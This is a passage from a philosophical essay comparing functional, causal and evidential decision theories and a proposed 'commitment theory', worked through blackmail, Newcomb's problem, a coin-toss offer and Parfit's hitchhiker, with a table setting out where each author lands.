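MacAskill points out that people can evaluate many things besides acts, including characters, motives and sets of rules. His "global" version of CDT evaluates each by its own effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell who is a cooperator. He sees no contradiction, because the two verdicts concern different things. He therefore thinks that if FDT is a theory about which procedure to follow, it does not compete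 with CDT and EDT.

Schwarz suggests that the engineer could instead change what the agent wants. A vengeful CDT agent would rather expose a blackmailer than pay, so nobody blackmails him, and a CDT agent who cares about her clone cooperates with her. Both act rationally by ordinary standards. They would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

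Gauthier replies that a rational disposition cannot produce irrational acts, because the disposition determines which acts are rational. He could add that the drugged man has stopped acting on reasons, whereas a constrained maximiser still thinks about whom to trust. That difference is real, but it does not answer the main objection. By the time she has to keep her side of the bargain, she has already received the benefits of being trustworthy, and the critic asks why past benefits give her a reason to keep it.

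Gauthier later gave a partial answer by tightening his standard. In a 1994 essay, he argued that a person should carry out a plan only if adopting and completing it leaves her better off than she would have been without it. She should therefore keep a promise that got her something worth having, but need not carry out a threat that failed to deter.

Meacham has a more general reply to people who ask why an agent should do what seemed best by her initial probabilities. If they assume that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility now, he says, they have assumed what they need to prove. If they are asking why anyone should believe his theory, he answers that its verdicts are more plausible in cases such as Eve's. This is fair, but MacAskill can argue the same way from the case with the bomb in the left-hand box, and neither has a neutral way to decide which example should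 count for more.

A proposal from July 2026 avoids the dispute by accepting the critics' use of the word "rational". It treats FDT and its relatives as a theory of commitment, separate from decision theory. Decision theory is about which acts are rational, while commitment theory is about which irrational acts a person should bind her later self to perform. Almost everyone agrees that it is good to commit, before a blackmailer makes his threat, to refusing him. The proposal generalises this into a single commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment behaves as FDT recommends, but can still admit that taking the box with the bomb is a terrible choice.

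The proposal goes further than MacAskill's global CDT in one respect. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, he would have paid $10,000 to anyone he predicted would pay on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent who hears of the offer only after the coin has landed tails has no earlier plan to follow, and if she evaluates dispositions by what she now knows, paying just loses $100. The general commitment still applies to her, because before the toss she would have wanted to be the sort of person who pays.

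The proposal applies only to people who have actually made the commitment. On this reading, someone who never made it has no reason to refuse a blackmailer who has already made his threat. Whether people can keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is a psychological question. The proposal also does not help answer the question of logical dependence.

### Who pays the driver

Parfit's hitchhiker shows where these authors part company. The verdicts on Greene and Schwarz in the table are inferences from their general views.

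| | In the city | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Gauthier** | Pays | She made the agreement, and the driver could partly read her |
| **McClennen** | Pays | She resolved in the desert to pay |
| **Meacham** | Pays | Paying belongs to the best strategy by her initial probabilities |
| **Greene** | Pays | Followers of theories that pay do better across the cases people face |
| **Commitment theory** | Pays, irrationally | She has made the general commitment |
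| **MacAskill, Schwarz** | Should not pay if she cares only about her own gain | It was still good to be someone who would |

Parfit belongs in the last row when he presents the theory that a rational person pursues her own interests. He uses cases like this one to show that the theory can tell people to become disposed to act irrationally.

Gauthier and McClennen differ from FDT in a variant of the story where the driver finds the agent unconscious and decides whether to rescue her by reading her diary to work out how she reasons. She wakes up in the city having made neither the agreement that would give Gauthier's agent a reason to pay nor the plan that would give McClennen's agent one. Meacham's agent still pays, as an FDT agent does.

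Now suppose the driver never opens the diary and rescues people with blue eyes, because he has noticed that they usually pay. An FDT agent keeps her money, just as she takes both boxes when a predictor bases its prediction on eye colour. If the correlation is strong enough, an agent who follows the evidential version of Meacham's theory presumably still pays, because under her initial probabilities, a strategy of paying is evidence that she has blue eyes.
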